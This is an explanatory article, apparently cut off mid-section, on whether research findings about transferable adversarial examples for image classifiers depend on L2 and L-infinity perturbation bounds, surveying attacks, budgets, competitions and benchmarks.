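# Do findings about transferable adversarial examples hold beyond p-norm bounds?

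## What is a transfer attack, and what does a p-norm bound limit?

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered so that a machine-learning model gets it wrong, although a person would still give it the original label. Most research uses photographs. For example, an attacker slightly changes the pixel values of a cat photo, and a classifier (a model that sorts images into classes) switches its label from "cat" to "dog", while people still see a cat. Szegedy and colleagues reported the effect in neural networks in 2013. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) noted in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* that the same altered image often fools several classifiers, even when they have different architectures or learned from different parts of the training data. Researchers call this transferability, and an attack that relies on it a transfer attack.

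Studies of transfer attacks nearly always limit the attacker to changes that are small by a kind of mathematical measure called a p-norm. Whether their findings hold for other changes depends on what that limit allows.

### Surrogate and target

In a transfer attack, the attacker makes an adversarial example on a surrogate model, which they can inspect, to fool a target model whose internals are hidden. *A Survey on Transferability of Adversarial Examples Across Deep Neural Networks* (Gu, Jia and colleagues, 2023) defines transfer for examples that make the surrogate's top answer wrong. Such an example transfers if the target's top answer is also wrong.

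An untargeted attack succeeds with any wrong answer. In a targeted attack, the attacker picks the wrong answer beforehand, and both models have to give it. Targeted attacks are stricter because, as Carlini and Wagner (2016) point out in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, an attacker who can reach every wrong class can also solve the untargeted problem by keeping the result closest to the original image.

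Attacks also differ in what the attacker knows. A white-box attacker has the target's architecture, parameters and gradients; a black-box attacker is one without this access. *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* (Dong, Fu and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes black-box attacks by what the attacker can learn from the target. Score-based attacks use the probabilities the target returns when queried, while decision-based attacks use only the returned label. Transfer attacks need no queries, but the paper assumes that the attacker has the training data and can train a substitute model on it.

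Published transfer rates do not all use the same denominator. Suppose an attacker makes 1,000 adversarial examples, 800 of which fool the surrogate. The target misclassifies 350 of the 1,000. Of those 350, 320 also fooled the surrogate, and 60 were made from images that the target already misclassified in their original form. The target classified all the other originals correctly.

- Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, would divide 350 by 1,000 and report 35%.
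- Gu and colleagues' "fooling rate" looks only at examples that fooled the surrogate: 320 out of 800, or 40%.
- Dong and colleagues count only images that the target originally got right, which gives 290 out of 940, or 31%.

Wang and colleagues use "attack success rate" in its plain sense, the share of adversarial examples that a given model gets wrong.

### What a threat model states

A threat model specifies what the attacker wants, knows and may change. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues argue in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) that without a threat model, the claim that a model is robust is either impossible to refute or trivially false. No defence of the classifier would help against an attacker with no limits, who could flip bits in the model's weights or alter a picture so heavily that it shows something else.

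A p-norm bound limits how much an attacker may change an input. Carlini and colleagues explain that it assumes a small change under the chosen norm does not alter the input's true class, so the model's answer should not change either. They also hold attackers to the norm that a defence names. If a defence claims to withstand L2 changes up to 1.5, an attacker who beats it with L-infinity changes below 0.1 has learned something useful about the system but has not disproved the claim.

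### What the norms measure

To a model, a colour image is a list of numbers, one each for red, green and blue at every pixel. They run from 0 to 255, or from 0 to 1 after rescaling. Subtracting the original image $x$ from the altered one gives the change $\delta$, a list of the same length $d$. The p-norm condenses that list into a single number:

$$\lVert\delta\rVert_p=\Big(\sum_{i=1}^{d}|\delta_i|^p\Big)^{1/p}$$

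With $p=1$ this is the sum of the sizes of all the changes. With $p=2$ it is the ordinary Euclidean length. As $p$ grows, the largest entry dominates the sum, and in the limit, L-infinity, nothing else counts. L0, which is a norm only by courtesy, is the number of entries that changed at all. (For colour images Carlini and Wagner count pixels instead, so that altering the red, green and blue of one pixel counts once.)

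Take a toy image of four values and two different changes to it:

| Change | L0 | L1 | L2 | L-infinity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (4, −3, 0, 0) | 2 | 7 | 5 | 4 |
| (2, 2, −2, 2) | 4 | 8 | 4 | 2 |

The second change is larger under L0 and L1 but smaller under L2 and L-infinity, because the norms give different weight to the number of values changed. According to *Should Adversarial Attacks Use Pixel p-Norm?* (2019), if $s$ values each change by the amount $a$, the p-norm is $a\,s^{1/p}$. Changing four times as many values by the same amount therefore multiplies L1 by four and L2 by two, and leaves L-infinity unchanged.

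Some studies report the root-mean-square error, or RMSE, which is the L2 norm divided by $\sqrt d$. The two changes in the table have RMSEs of 2.5 and 2. Unlike the L2 norm, RMSE does not grow merely because an image has more pixels.

A p-norm bound is the condition $\lVert\delta\rVert_p\le\epsilon$. The images that satisfy it form a ball of radius $\epsilon$ around the original, and researchers call $\epsilon$ the budget. An L2 ball is round, but an L-infinity ball is a cube because each pixel value can change by up to $\epsilon$ independently of the others.

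### How an attack spends its budget

The standard attack problem is

$$\max_{\delta}\ \mathcal L\big(f_s(x+\delta),\,y\big)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \lVert\delta\rVert_p\le\epsilon$$

where $f_s$ is the surrogate, $y$ the true label, and $\mathcal L$ the loss, a number that is high when the model gives the true label little probability. The altered image must also stay a legal image, with no value below 0 or above 1. For a targeted attack, the attacker instead minimises the loss for the chosen wrong label. (Some attacks turn the problem round and look for the smallest change that fools the model at all.) The target model appears nowhere in the formula. The attacker pushes the surrogate as far into error as the budget allows, and whether the target follows is something only an experiment can settle.

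Goodfellow and colleagues solved the L-infinity version approximately in a single step, the fast gradient sign method or FGSM. The gradient $g$ of the loss gives, for each pixel value, the rate at which the loss rises as that value increases. If the loss behaved like a straight line near $x$, a change $\delta$ would raise it by $\sum_i g_i\delta_i$. With every $\delta_i$ free to range between $-\epsilon$ and $\epsilon$, the best choice is to move each value the full distance in whichever direction helps:

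$$x^{adv}=x+\epsilon\cdot\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x \mathcal L(f_s(x),y)\big)$$

The gain is $\epsilon\sum_i|g_i|$, which grows with the number of values. Goodfellow and colleagues use this growth to explain adversarial examples. In a linear model with $n$ weights of average size $m$, the best change shifts the output by $\epsilon m n$ while no single value moves by more than $\epsilon$. Under an L2 bound, the same reasoning gives a different step, $\delta=\epsilon\,g/\lVert g\rVert_2$, which mostly changes the values with the steepest gradients and changes the rest very little.

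Real networks are not straight lines, so a single large step can overshoot. Projected gradient descent (PGD), which Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, treat as the natural multi-step attack, takes many small steps and recomputes the gradient after each:

$$x^{t+1}=\Pi\big(x^t+\alpha\cdot\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x \mathcal L(f_s(x^t),y))\big)$$

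Here $\alpha$ is the step size and $\Pi$ is the projection, which moves any image outside the ball to the nearest point in it. For L-infinity this means clipping each value separately. If a pixel value starts at 100 and the budget is 16, it may range from 84 to 116, so a step to 118 is clipped to 116. For L2 the projection multiplies the whole change by $\epsilon/\lVert\delta\rVert_2$, which shortens it without changing its direction. Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from as many as 100,000 random starting points in the ball around an image and found that the final losses clustered tightly. They took this as evidence that other attacks using only gradients would not do much better.

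That evidence concerns the model under direct attack, and transfer behaves differently. In a benchmark of 1,000 images, Wang and colleagues made adversarial examples on a ResNet-50, a widely used convolutional network, with an L-infinity budget of 16/255. One-step FGSM fooled the ResNet-50 itself 49.2% of the time, while the iterative version, with ten steps of 1.6/255, fooled it 99.6% of the time. On VGG-16, another convolutional network, the single step did better, with 54.6% against 36.5% for the iterative attack. It also did better on a vision transformer, which has a quite different architecture, with 11.9% against 7.5%. Adding momentum, which carries part of the earlier gradients into each new step, raised the iterative attack's success rate to 57.9% on VGG-16 and 14.5% on the transformer. All of these attacks had the same budget, so the size of the permitted change alone is a poor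 guide to how well an example will transfer.

### The two balls around a 224×224 image

Wang and colleagues resize their images to 224 by 224 pixels, a common input size. With three colours per pixel that makes $d=150{,}528$ values, and $\sqrt d\approx 388$. For any change at all,

$$\lVert\delta\rVert_\infty\ \le\ \lVert\delta\rVert_2\ \le\ \sqrt d\,\lVert\delta\rVert_\infty$$

The left inequality holds because the largest squared entry is one of the $d$ terms that L2 adds up, and the right one holds because none of those terms can exceed it. The left becomes an equality when only one value changes, and the right when every value changes by the same amount.

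In 224×224 images, the gap between those extremes is large. An L-infinity budget of 16/255, or 0.063 on the 0-to-1 scale, allows an L2 norm of up to $388\times 16/255\approx 24.3$, which is an RMSE of 16 on the 0-to-255 scale. FGSM produces an L2 norm at or near this limit because it moves every value with a nonzero gradient by the full 16 steps, unless many values reach black or white first.

An L2 ball of radius 24.3 therefore contains the whole L-infinity ball, along with many perturbations that the L-infinity bound forbids. For example, turning a black square of 14 by 14 pixels pure white changes 588 values by 1.0 each, for an L2 norm of about 24.2. This is just within the L2 bound, although each value changes by almost sixteen times the L-infinity limit.

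With a tighter L2 budget, neither ball contains the other. At an L2 radius of 3, an attacker can turn three black pixels white, which exceeds the L-infinity limit of 16/255. But an attacker who changes every value equally can move each by only about 2 steps out of 255, compared with 16 under L-infinity. L-infinity allows small changes to every value but no large change to any, while under L2 the attacker can change some values more by changing others less.

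### Small, unseen and label-preserving

Some changes that people would miss fall outside both balls. Shifting a photograph of gravel one pixel to the right gives every pixel its neighbour's old value. If neighbouring values differ by a root-mean-square of 40 steps, the L2 norm of the shift is $388\times 40/255\approx 61$, two and a half times the maximum of 24.3 under an L-infinity bound of 16/255. The shift's L-infinity norm is the largest difference between neighbours anywhere in the picture, so a single edge of 17 steps exceeds the bound. If the picture is a pattern of black and white stripes one pixel wide, the shift turns every black value white and every white value black. Its L2 norm is then 388, the largest possible for an image of this size, but a viewer sees the same stripes. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018)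 also uses the one-pixel shift as an example of a change that is subtle to people but, for most images, large in any p-norm.

Such shifts also affect models. Azulay and Weiss (2018), in *Why do deep convolutional networks generalize so poorly to small image transformations?*, moved images by one pixel, a difference they judged imperceptible, and recorded how often a network's top answer changed. It changed nearly 30% of the time for some networks when a small picture was placed inside a larger frame, and mostly between 5% and 14% of the time with ordinary crops. The shifts were not chosen to cause errors, and some corrected a wrong answer, so these percentages are not attack success rates. But a deliberate attacker could clearly use such shifts, which fall outside the norm ball.

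An adversarial example is unrestricted when no p-norm on the pixels limits the change. The attacker might recolour a car, rotate the picture by a few degrees or have a generative model redraw it. *Constructing Unrestricted Adversarial Examples with Generative Models* (2018) presents this as a strict generalisation of norm-bounded examples. It drops only the requirement of a small norm, so the model must still be wrong and people must still agree on the label. In *SCOOTER*, Fazlija, Zühlke and colleagues (2025) also require that people rate the altered images as no more modified-looking than real ones, within a set tolerance. Six attacks from the unrestricted literature failed that condition in their tests with people, so a definition that includes it would exclude much of what researchers call unrestricted. In the wider usage, "unrestricted" means only that there is no norm bound, and the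 visibility of the change can be measured separately.

Much of the literature does not distinguish between a change being small in norm, people not seeing it, and the image keeping its true label. A change can have some of these properties and lack others, in most combinations. The shifted gravel is unseen and keeps its label but is not small. The white 14-by-14 square is small by the L2 standard of 24.3 and usually does not change the label, yet anyone can see it. Goodfellow and colleagues changed the pixels of handwritten digits by a quarter of their full range and argued that this was fair because people read such images without difficulty, which means that the labels are preserved, not that the change is invisible.

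An image's true label can also change while the norm of the perturbation stays small. Erasing one short stroke, for example, may turn one digit into another with only a small L2 change. *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (2020) uses such changes to attack handwritten-digit models trained to resist norm-bounded perturbations. These models have learned not to respond to small changes, even ones that alter the digit, so they keep their old answer. The attack can reduce their true accuracy to the level of random guessing.

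Gilmer and colleagues distinguish two kinds of "unseen" change. People may be unable to tell an altered image from its original, or the image may merely arouse no suspicion when seen by itself. A recoloured car is visibly different from the original but may well arouse no suspicion. Some attackers don't need their changes to be unseen in either sense. For example, someone illegally streaming a pay-per-view boxing match can crop it or re-film it off a television screen to get past an automated copyright filter. Viewers can see the alteration, but they will put up with it as long as they can follow the fight.

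## Why do transfer studies use p-norm bounds?

The convention developed over several papers. Between 2013 and 2017, researchers went from looking for the smallest change that fools a model to fixing a maximum change in advance and counting how many models it fools. The usual limit in transfer studies, 16/255 in L-infinity, dates from the end of that period, and researchers made it standard without giving an argument for it.

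### From the smallest change to a fixed budget

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, set no budget at all. They picked a wrong label $l$ and looked for the nearest image to which the network would give it:

$$\min_{r}\ \lVert r\rVert_2\quad\text{subject to}\quad f(x+r)=l,\quad x+r\in[0,1]^m$$

Szegedy and colleagues needed a measure of distance because they wanted to refute a claim that many people assumed was true, that a good model would keep giving the right class within some small enough radius of a training image. They found counterexamples very close to the original images. For AlexNet, an early classifier of photographs from the large ImageNet collection, the root-mean-square change in pixel values averaged 0.0065 over 64 images on a 0-to-1 scale, or about 1.7 on a 0-to-255 scale. For models that classify handwritten digits, it was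 between 15 and 36 on the 0-to-255 scale.

They also tested each digit model's adversarial examples on the other models. Examples from a small network, with an average change of 15 steps, fooled a somewhat larger network 6.6% of the time. Examples from a heavily regularised linear classifier, with an average change of 36 steps, fooled the same larger network 47% of the time. The source models differed as well as the sizes of the changes, so this is only weak evidence that bigger changes transfer better.

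Goodfellow and colleagues justified the switch to L-infinity by the limited precision of digital images. An 8-bit image discards differences smaller than 1/255 of the brightness range, so they argued that a classifier should not respond to a perturbation that changes every pixel value by less than that. This is a good reason to prefer L-infinity, since a sensor's precision applies to each value separately. It is also a reason for a tiny budget. On ImageNet they used an ε of 0.007, which they matched to the smallest bit of an 8-bit image after the network's rescaling.

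The camera argument does not justify their much larger budget for digits, 0.25. For that budget, they reasoned that each pixel means roughly "ink" or "no ink", so a classifier ought to tolerate a good deal of grey. The same norm therefore had two separate justifications from the start. Neither covers 16/255 on a colour photograph. A camera that imprecise would record only about 16 levels of each colour.

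The first large transfer study on ImageNet had no bound either. In *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2016) included a distance penalty in their formula but set its weight to zero. They controlled the size of the change through the optimiser's learning rate and reported the RMSE afterwards. In their main untargeted experiments with a single surrogate, the RMSE was about 23 on the 0–255 pixel scale. The L-infinity bound that later became standard, 16/255, limits the RMSE to 16, so these images fall outside it.

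### The 2017 competition

*Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and colleagues, 2018) describes a contest that Google Brain organised for the NIPS 2017 machine-learning conference. Teams submitted attack and defence programs, and the final round had 91 untargeted attacks, 65 targeted attacks and 107 defences. The attacks could not query the defences while making their images, so they had to rely on transfer.

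The organisers split 5,000 unpublished images into batches of 100 and randomly assigned each batch an L-infinity limit of 4, 8, 12 or 16 out of 255. They gave each attack the limit as an input, then projected every image it returned into the ball, so exceeding the limit gave no advantage. An untargeted attack earned a point each time a defence mislabelled one of its images. The best untargeted attack scored 78% of the possible points, against 35% for the organisers' FGSM baseline. The best targeted attack scored 40%.

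One team won both attack tracks with the momentum method. *Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum* (Dong, Liao and colleagues, 2017) describes the method and uses an ε of 16 in its main comparisons. The team also won the defence track. According to *Defense against Adversarial Attacks Using High-Level Representation Guided Denoiser* (2017), they trained that entry on 14 kinds of attack, all with an ε of 16.

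| Study | Measure | Size on the 0–255 scale | How the size came about |
|---|---|---|---|
| Szegedy and colleagues | RMSE | 1.7 (photographs), 15–36 (digits) | Minimised by the attack |
| Goodfellow and colleagues | L-infinity | About 1 (photographs), 64 (digits) | Fixed in advance |
| Liu and colleagues | RMSE | 1.2–1.6 in one test, about 23 in another | Measured afterwards |
| Kurakin and colleagues | L-infinity | 4, 8, 12 or 16 | Drawn at random per batch |
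| Dong and colleagues | L-infinity | 16 | Fixed in advance |

The field seems to have inherited its default budget of 16 from the 2017 contest, along with the contest's images and its winning attack, the momentum method. This is an inference, but the evidence is fairly clear. In their 2026 benchmark, Wang and colleagues adopt 16/255, the loosest of the contest's four budgets, "following common practice". They set the step size by the rule in the momentum paper, which divides the budget by the number of steps, and several families of attack in the benchmark run on top of the momentum method by default. The test set is 1,000 "ImageNet-compatible" images, which matches the development set that the organisers released to competitors.

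A new attack's improvement over older ones also looks largest at the loosest budget. At a budget of 16, adversarial examples that Dong and colleagues made on one network with their momentum attack fooled a ResNet-152 35.6% of the time, compared with 16.2% for the plain iterative attack. They found that success on that target grows roughly in proportion to ε, so at a budget of 4 the gap would probably have been a few percentage points. This may have helped keep 16 in use, though nobody gives it as a reason.

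### What the bound makes easy

A p-norm bound is easy to enforce. The competition's organisers applied the same clipping operation to the output of 156 attack programs without knowing how any of them worked. No comparable operation takes an arbitrary image and returns the nearest one that people would still call a cat. *Why study perturbative adversarial attacks?*, an undated forum post, speculates that much of the appeal is that one short equation defines the problem and solving it takes no knowledge of the domain.

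That is a real advantage, but it doesn't favour any particular norm or budget, since projecting onto an L2 ball also takes little compute. Requiring a bound has also affected which attacks researchers compare. Dong and colleagues left out attacks that trade the size of the change against the loss, such as Szegedy and colleagues' attack, because they cannot guarantee a given distance. They added that these attacks transfer poorly anyway, but the requirement would have excluded them even if they had transferred well.

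A fixed budget also lets researchers rank attacks by a single number, the transfer rate. Without one, they have to compare both transfer rate and distortion. Liu and colleagues' single-surrogate examples had an RMSE of about 23, while those made on four surrogates at once had an RMSE of about 17 and transferred better. The second attack was clearly better because it achieved more transfer with less distortion. If its RMSE had been 30, it would have been unclear which attack was better.

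Two attacks with the same ε can still make changes of different sizes. Dong and colleagues noticed that momentum keeps the steps in a steadier direction, which makes the total change larger in L2 under the same L-infinity limit. They suggested that this may be part of why their method transfers. If so, some of its advantage comes from making larger changes within the same limit.

The best attack can also depend on the budget. For the targeted track, the same team attacked two surrogates when ε was below 8 and five when it was 8 or more. A benchmark that runs every attack at ε = 16 cannot show such differences.

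P-norm bounds also spare researchers from having people check the label of every altered image. The winning defence's raw and normalised scores imply that each defence had to label about 725,000 altered images, and checking them all by hand would have been a project in itself. The organisers had checked the labels of the originals by hand, and the scoring formula carried those labels over to the altered versions. Goodfellow and colleagues had already described adversarial training as a procedure that copies labels from nearby points.

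People still have to judge the results when the target model uses a different set of labels. Liu and colleagues also sent 100 original and 400 altered images to Clarifai, a commercial image-recognition service that returns tags of its own choosing. ImageNet labels cannot be compared automatically with tags such as "veil" or "spirituality", so they compared them by hand. Of the targeted examples made using several surrogate models, 76% received tags irrelevant to the true label, and 18% received tags close to the intended wrong label.

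### A match with defences

Many defences are designed to resist changes within a p-norm ball. Adversarial training usually prepares a model for changes inside one, and a certificate is a proof that no change inside a given ball will alter the model's prediction for a given image. Both need an exactly specified set of changes, and an attack confined to the same set directly tests whether the defence works against them.

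The match holds only if the attack and the defence use the same norm and the same radius, and transfer studies often don't check this. Randomised smoothing, one of the five defences in Wang and colleagues' benchmark, gives certificates for L2 balls, but the benchmark attacks it with L-infinity changes. Seven of the twelve targets are ordinary networks whose makers claimed no robustness within any ball, so this reason doesn't apply to them.

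An exact definition also doesn't guarantee a reliable score. Finding the worst change inside a ball is computationally intractable in general, so a defence's reported robustness depends on the strength of the attack its designers tried. Gilmer and colleagues count 18 published defences that later work showed to be weaker than reported, although nobody disputed the definition of the ball. This is less of a problem for transfer studies because they measure how often a particular attack succeeds, not the worst case.

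### Why transfer needs a larger budget

The remaining reason is that a small enough change to an input doesn't change its true label. The other reasons depend on this one, since copying labels from the original inputs is valid only if those labels remain correct. Transfer attacks also challenge this reason the most.

A white-box attacker can stop as soon as the image crosses the surrogate's decision boundary, the surface in image space where the model's answer changes. But the target's boundary may lie a little further out in the chosen direction, and then the target still correctly classifies an image that has barely crossed the surrogate's. Because the attacker doesn't know where the target's boundary is, they have to push the image further past the surrogate's.

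Liu and colleagues found that larger perturbations transferred much more often. They used 100 images that all five of their networks classified correctly, and ran essentially the same attack at two learning rates. When the perturbations had an RMSE between 1.2 and 1.6, the adversarial examples always fooled the network they were made on, but the other networks still classified 84% to 100% of them correctly. When the RMSE was about 23, the other networks classified only 5% to 39% correctly.

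They also took one image and plotted the region around it in which each network gave the right answer. The outer edges of these regions lined up well across networks, but one network's region had a small hole that the others lacked. An attack that looks for the nearest error can land in such a hole, and the resulting example won't transfer.

Some of the errors at the larger perturbation size come from image degradation rather than adversarial structure. As a control, Liu and colleagues added random noise with an RMSE of 23.6. The five networks still classified between 67% and 86% of the noisy images correctly, so the weakest was wrong a third of the time without any attack. A high attack success rate at a large perturbation size therefore partly reflects how poorly the target handles degraded images.

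A larger perturbation alone isn't enough to make targeted attacks transfer. With a single surrogate, at most 4% of Liu and colleagues' targeted examples made another network give the intended label, and raising the RMSE from 23 to 31 did not help. With four surrogates and an RMSE of about 30, between 11% and 46% of the examples made the fifth network give the intended label.

Transfer studies may no longer need a budget as large as 16/255, because stronger attacks can evidently make up for much of the reduction. *Towards Evaluating Transfer-based Attacks Systematically, Practically, and Fairly* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2023) used half that budget, 8/255, in a benchmark of ten networks. A plain iterative attack from a ResNet-50 left the other networks about 88% accurate on average. The benchmark's best combination of known tricks, which included randomly resizing and shifting the image and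 adding noise at each step, lowered average accuracy to 42% across all choices of surrogate.

The original argument for label preservation no longer applies at a budget of 8 or 16. A change of less than one step out of 255 preserves the label almost by definition, because the altered image could be saved as the same file. At 16 steps, the label survives only if people can still recognise what the picture shows, which depends on the particular picture and class. It seems safe to assume they can for most ImageNet photographs. Four of the five networks still recognised over 70% of images under random noise with a larger RMSE, so the content was evidently still there.

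The claim is weaker where classes differ by fine detail. In *Beyond Attack Success Rate*, Curl, Ampomah and colleagues (2026) test transfer on medical images and warn that small perturbations may alter diagnostically relevant features without leaving visible artefacts. If a change removes the faint texture on which a diagnosis depends, the original label may no longer be right. An evaluation would then count a model as fooled for correctly changing its answer.

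### Do attackers need small changes?

The reasons so far concern what is convenient to measure. Gilmer and colleagues reviewed well over fifty papers on defences and found that all of them set nearly the same rules for the attacker, who receives a randomly chosen image and may change it only within a p-norm ball. They conclude that few real attackers work under such a limit.

They then looked for real systems whose attackers must make an indistinguishable change, preserve the content, avoid suspicion, or deliver some payload, and for systems whose attackers face no constraint. They found plausible attackers for every case except indistinguishable changes. For example, someone sending spam as a picture composes the image from scratch, so there is no original for it to resemble, and a thief trying to unlock a stolen phone can show its camera anything.

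They note that papers on defences often describe an attacker who subtly alters a stop sign so that a self-driving car misreads it. Knocking the sign over would work against every model and take no expertise, whereas the alteration takes expertise and may not transfer to the car's model. An invisible adversarial pattern on a licence plate is not much more useful to an attacker, because a misread plate goes to a human reviewer, who reads it correctly. A spray that makes the plate overexpose in photographs stops both the model and the reviewer from reading it.

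Gilmer and colleagues accept that subtle changes can help attackers deny what they did or keep using a trick for longer before anyone notices. But an attacker who can't find an invisible change will settle for a visible one, which a hard limit at ε rules out.

They showed this on a well-known defence for handwritten digits, which nobody had broken inside its L-infinity ball of 0.3. They changed the background freely but left each digit and a two-pixel margin around it untouched. The defence classified none of these images correctly. Drawing a straight line across the image at a random angle also fooled the defence, with a median of six tries and no access to the model.

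The objection has limits. Gilmer and colleagues describe their scenarios as sketches, not full analyses of the systems involved, and their statement that "we found no example" only applies up to 2018. The objection is also aimed at papers that claim to improve security, so researchers who use adversarial examples to study how networks differ from people can ignore most of it.

### The case for the ball as a test

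The same paper gives the clearest defence of the convention, perhaps because Ian Goodfellow, who co-wrote it, had helped to introduce the L-infinity ball. According to the paper, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy meant the ball as "a toy problem where evaluation would be easy", and hoped that a solution would carry over to other problems. Automatic scoring is difficult outside the ball, but inside it a computer can simply give each altered input the label of the original.

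In a personal capacity, Goodfellow adds that work on small-norm changes can be useful basic research and may have implications for security later. Goodfellow also disagrees with the co-authors' view that a model with more errors overall is easier to attack, arguing that ease of attack depends on whether errors are easy to find, repeatable and shared between models. For example, the images FGSM produces are a vanishingly small part of the space of images, yet they cause errors almost every time on most undefended models. On this view, transferable errors are worth studying even if they are rare and the attackers who would use them are hypothetical.

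Failure inside the p-norm ball is also informative, because a model that fails there also fails against any attacker whose options include the ball. An attacker who may do more can always choose to do less, a principle that Gilmer and colleagues themselves use to spot faulty evaluations. Passing a test inside the ball proves little, since an attacker may also make changes outside it.

A success rate measured inside the p-norm ball is a lower bound for an attacker with more freedom, who could use the same images. Comparisons between attacks have no such guarantee. If attack A transfers better than attack B at 16/255, A's approach may not transfer better when both can recolour or redraw the image. Similarly, an explanation of why examples transfer inside the ball may not hold outside it, even if the ball is a good test of whether a model is vulnerable.

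Defences developed under p-norm bounds have not carried over to other constraints as well as hoped. Gilmer and colleagues report that the best defences mostly optimise the norm-ball score directly and do not seem to work under other constraints. Kurakin and colleagues also list overfitting to the training constraint as a remaining weakness of adversarial training.

### What recent studies use

Wang and colleagues' benchmark of more than a hundred attacks follows the 2017 pattern, though targeted attacks run for 300 steps. They define an adversarial example as one that looks realistic to people, but the only metric in their evaluation settings is attack success rate.

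Li and colleagues chose their smaller budgets, 8/255 in L-infinity and 5 in L2, so that the changes would be "almost imperceptible". On a 224×224 image, the L-infinity budget allows an RMSE of up to 8/255, while the L2 budget allows only about 3.3/255. Li and colleagues likewise score attacks only by the target models' accuracy.

In medical imaging, Curl and colleagues run each attack at L-infinity budgets of 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32 out of 255, which they describe as ranging from nearly imperceptible to clearly visible. They also report the L2 norm and two measures of image quality, the peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR) and the structural similarity index (SSIM), which compares local brightness, contrast and pattern.

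These extra figures add less than they seem to. PSNR is a function of RMSE alone:

$$\mathrm{PSNR}=20\log_{10}\frac{255}{\mathrm{RMSE}}$$

For images of a fixed size, PSNR ranks changes in exactly the reverse order of L2. In Curl and colleagues' results for vision transformers, the rank correlation with L2 is −1.00 for PSNR and −0.97 for SSIM, so both measures mostly repeat information about the size of the change. Both are also computed only after the attack has finished, so the L-infinity ball remains the only limit on the attack.

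## Do L2 and L-infinity evaluations give different answers?

L2 and L-infinity evaluations usually rank attacks similarly, but the size of the gap between two attacks can depend heavily on which norm is used. Some attacks transfer well under an L-infinity bound partly because their perturbations have larger L2 norms. L2 norm doesn't fully explain the differences in transfer, since two attacks can have almost the same L2 norm and very different success rates.

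### Early checks with an L2 budget

Most early transfer studies used only an L-infinity budget. A few repeated their experiments with an L2 budget to check that a new attack worked under both norms. For example, *Evading Defenses to Transferable Adversarial Examples by Translation-Invariant Attacks* (Dong, Pang and colleagues, 2019) did this for an attack on eight defended models.

The attack looks for a single change that raises the surrogate's loss on many slightly shifted copies of an image. Dong and colleagues reasoned that defended models rely on different parts of an image than ordinary models do, so a change that fits the surrogate too closely would not transfer to them. Shifts of up to seven pixels each way give 225 copies, and computing a gradient for each would be slow. The attack instead blurs the gradient of the unshifted image, which is nearly the same as averaging the 225 gradients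 if the network's gradient barely changes when the image moves by a few pixels.

The main experiments use an L-infinity budget of 16/255. An appendix repeats them with an L2 budget of $10\sqrt d$, which is an RMSE of 10 at any image size. The figures below are average success rates on the eight defended models when the attacker used four ordinary networks together as surrogates.

| Base attack | L-infinity, plain | L-infinity, blurred | L2, plain | L2, blurred |
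|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM (one step) | 21% | 36% | 21% | 22% |
| Momentum | 46% | 73% | 36% | 54% |
| Random resizing | 62% | 82% | 50% | 62% |

The three base attacks rank in the same order under both norms, and blurring raises every average. For FGSM, however, the gain shrinks from 15 points under L-infinity to 1 under L2, where the blurred version did worse than the plain one on four of the eight models. The main results alone suggest that blurring greatly helps one-step attacks, but the L2 results in the appendix suggest that it hardly matters.

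The L-infinity budget also allows larger changes (an RMSE of up to 16, against 10 for the L2 budget), so it is unclear how much of the fall from 82% to 62% comes from the change of norm and how much from the smaller budget.

Perturbation size can't fully explain the results, because plain FGSM averaged 21% under both budgets. Individual models also differed widely from that average. The denoiser that won the 2017 defence track mislabelled 4.9% of the L-infinity FGSM images and 18.1% of the L2 ones. It was trained on attacks with an L-infinity bound, so it had probably learned to remove that kind of change in particular. A defence that transforms its input, for example by JPEG compression, did worse on the L-infinity images, mislabelling 38.1% of them compared with 21.1% of the L2 ones.

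### Seven attacks in the same L-infinity ball

Changing one pixel by 16 intensity levels gives the same L-infinity norm as changing every pixel by 16. Chen, Tao and colleagues (2021) argue in *Measuring the Transferability of ℓ∞ Attacks by the ℓ2 Norm* that this often makes comparisons under an L-infinity bound unfair. They ran seven attacks that differ only in their optimiser, the rule that turns gradients into steps. One was plain gradient descent, two added forms of momentum, and the other four also adapted the step for each pixel value. They made adversarial examples from 1,000 ImageNet images on four surrogates, always with an L-infinity budget of 16, and tested them on nine targets, three of which had some form of adversarial training.

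Common attacks use very different amounts of this budget. PGD typically reaches an RMSE of about 7 and its momentum variants about 12, while FGSM comes close to the maximum of 16. Chen and colleagues attribute PGD's low RMSE to gradients that are large at a few pixels and small at most others.

Steps that cancel out probably contribute too. Suppose an attack takes ten steps of 1.6. A pixel value moves the full 16 only if all ten steps go the same way. If seven go one way and three the other, the value ends up 6.4 from where it started. If each step's direction were random, the RMSE would be about 5 ($1.6\times\sqrt{10}$), not far below PGD's. FGSM takes a single step, so nothing cancels, and adding momentum to an iterative attack makes reversals rarer. This may be why FGSM transferred better than the iterative attack in Wang and colleagues' benchmark, despite being much weaker on the surrogate.

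Chen and colleagues tested the role of L2 in three ways. In the first test, they ran every attack until the surrogate's loss reached the same preset level, then compared RMSE with transfer. Adam and two similar optimisers had the largest RMSE and transferred best, while the two momentum methods had the smallest and transferred worst. The only exception to this pattern was plain gradient descent, which had a larger RMSE than the attack ranked just above it for transfer.

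Momentum came last here, even though its usual RMSE is 12, compared with 7 for PGD. This is probably because momentum reaches the preset loss quickly and so stopped early, whereas the usual version runs for a fixed number of steps. If so, momentum lost its advantage in transfer once it no longer made larger changes, which fits Chen and colleagues' argument well.

For the second test, they added a term to the loss that rewards distance from the original image:

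$$\mathcal L'=\mathcal L\big(f_s(x),y\big)+\gamma\,\lVert x-x_{org}\rVert_2$$

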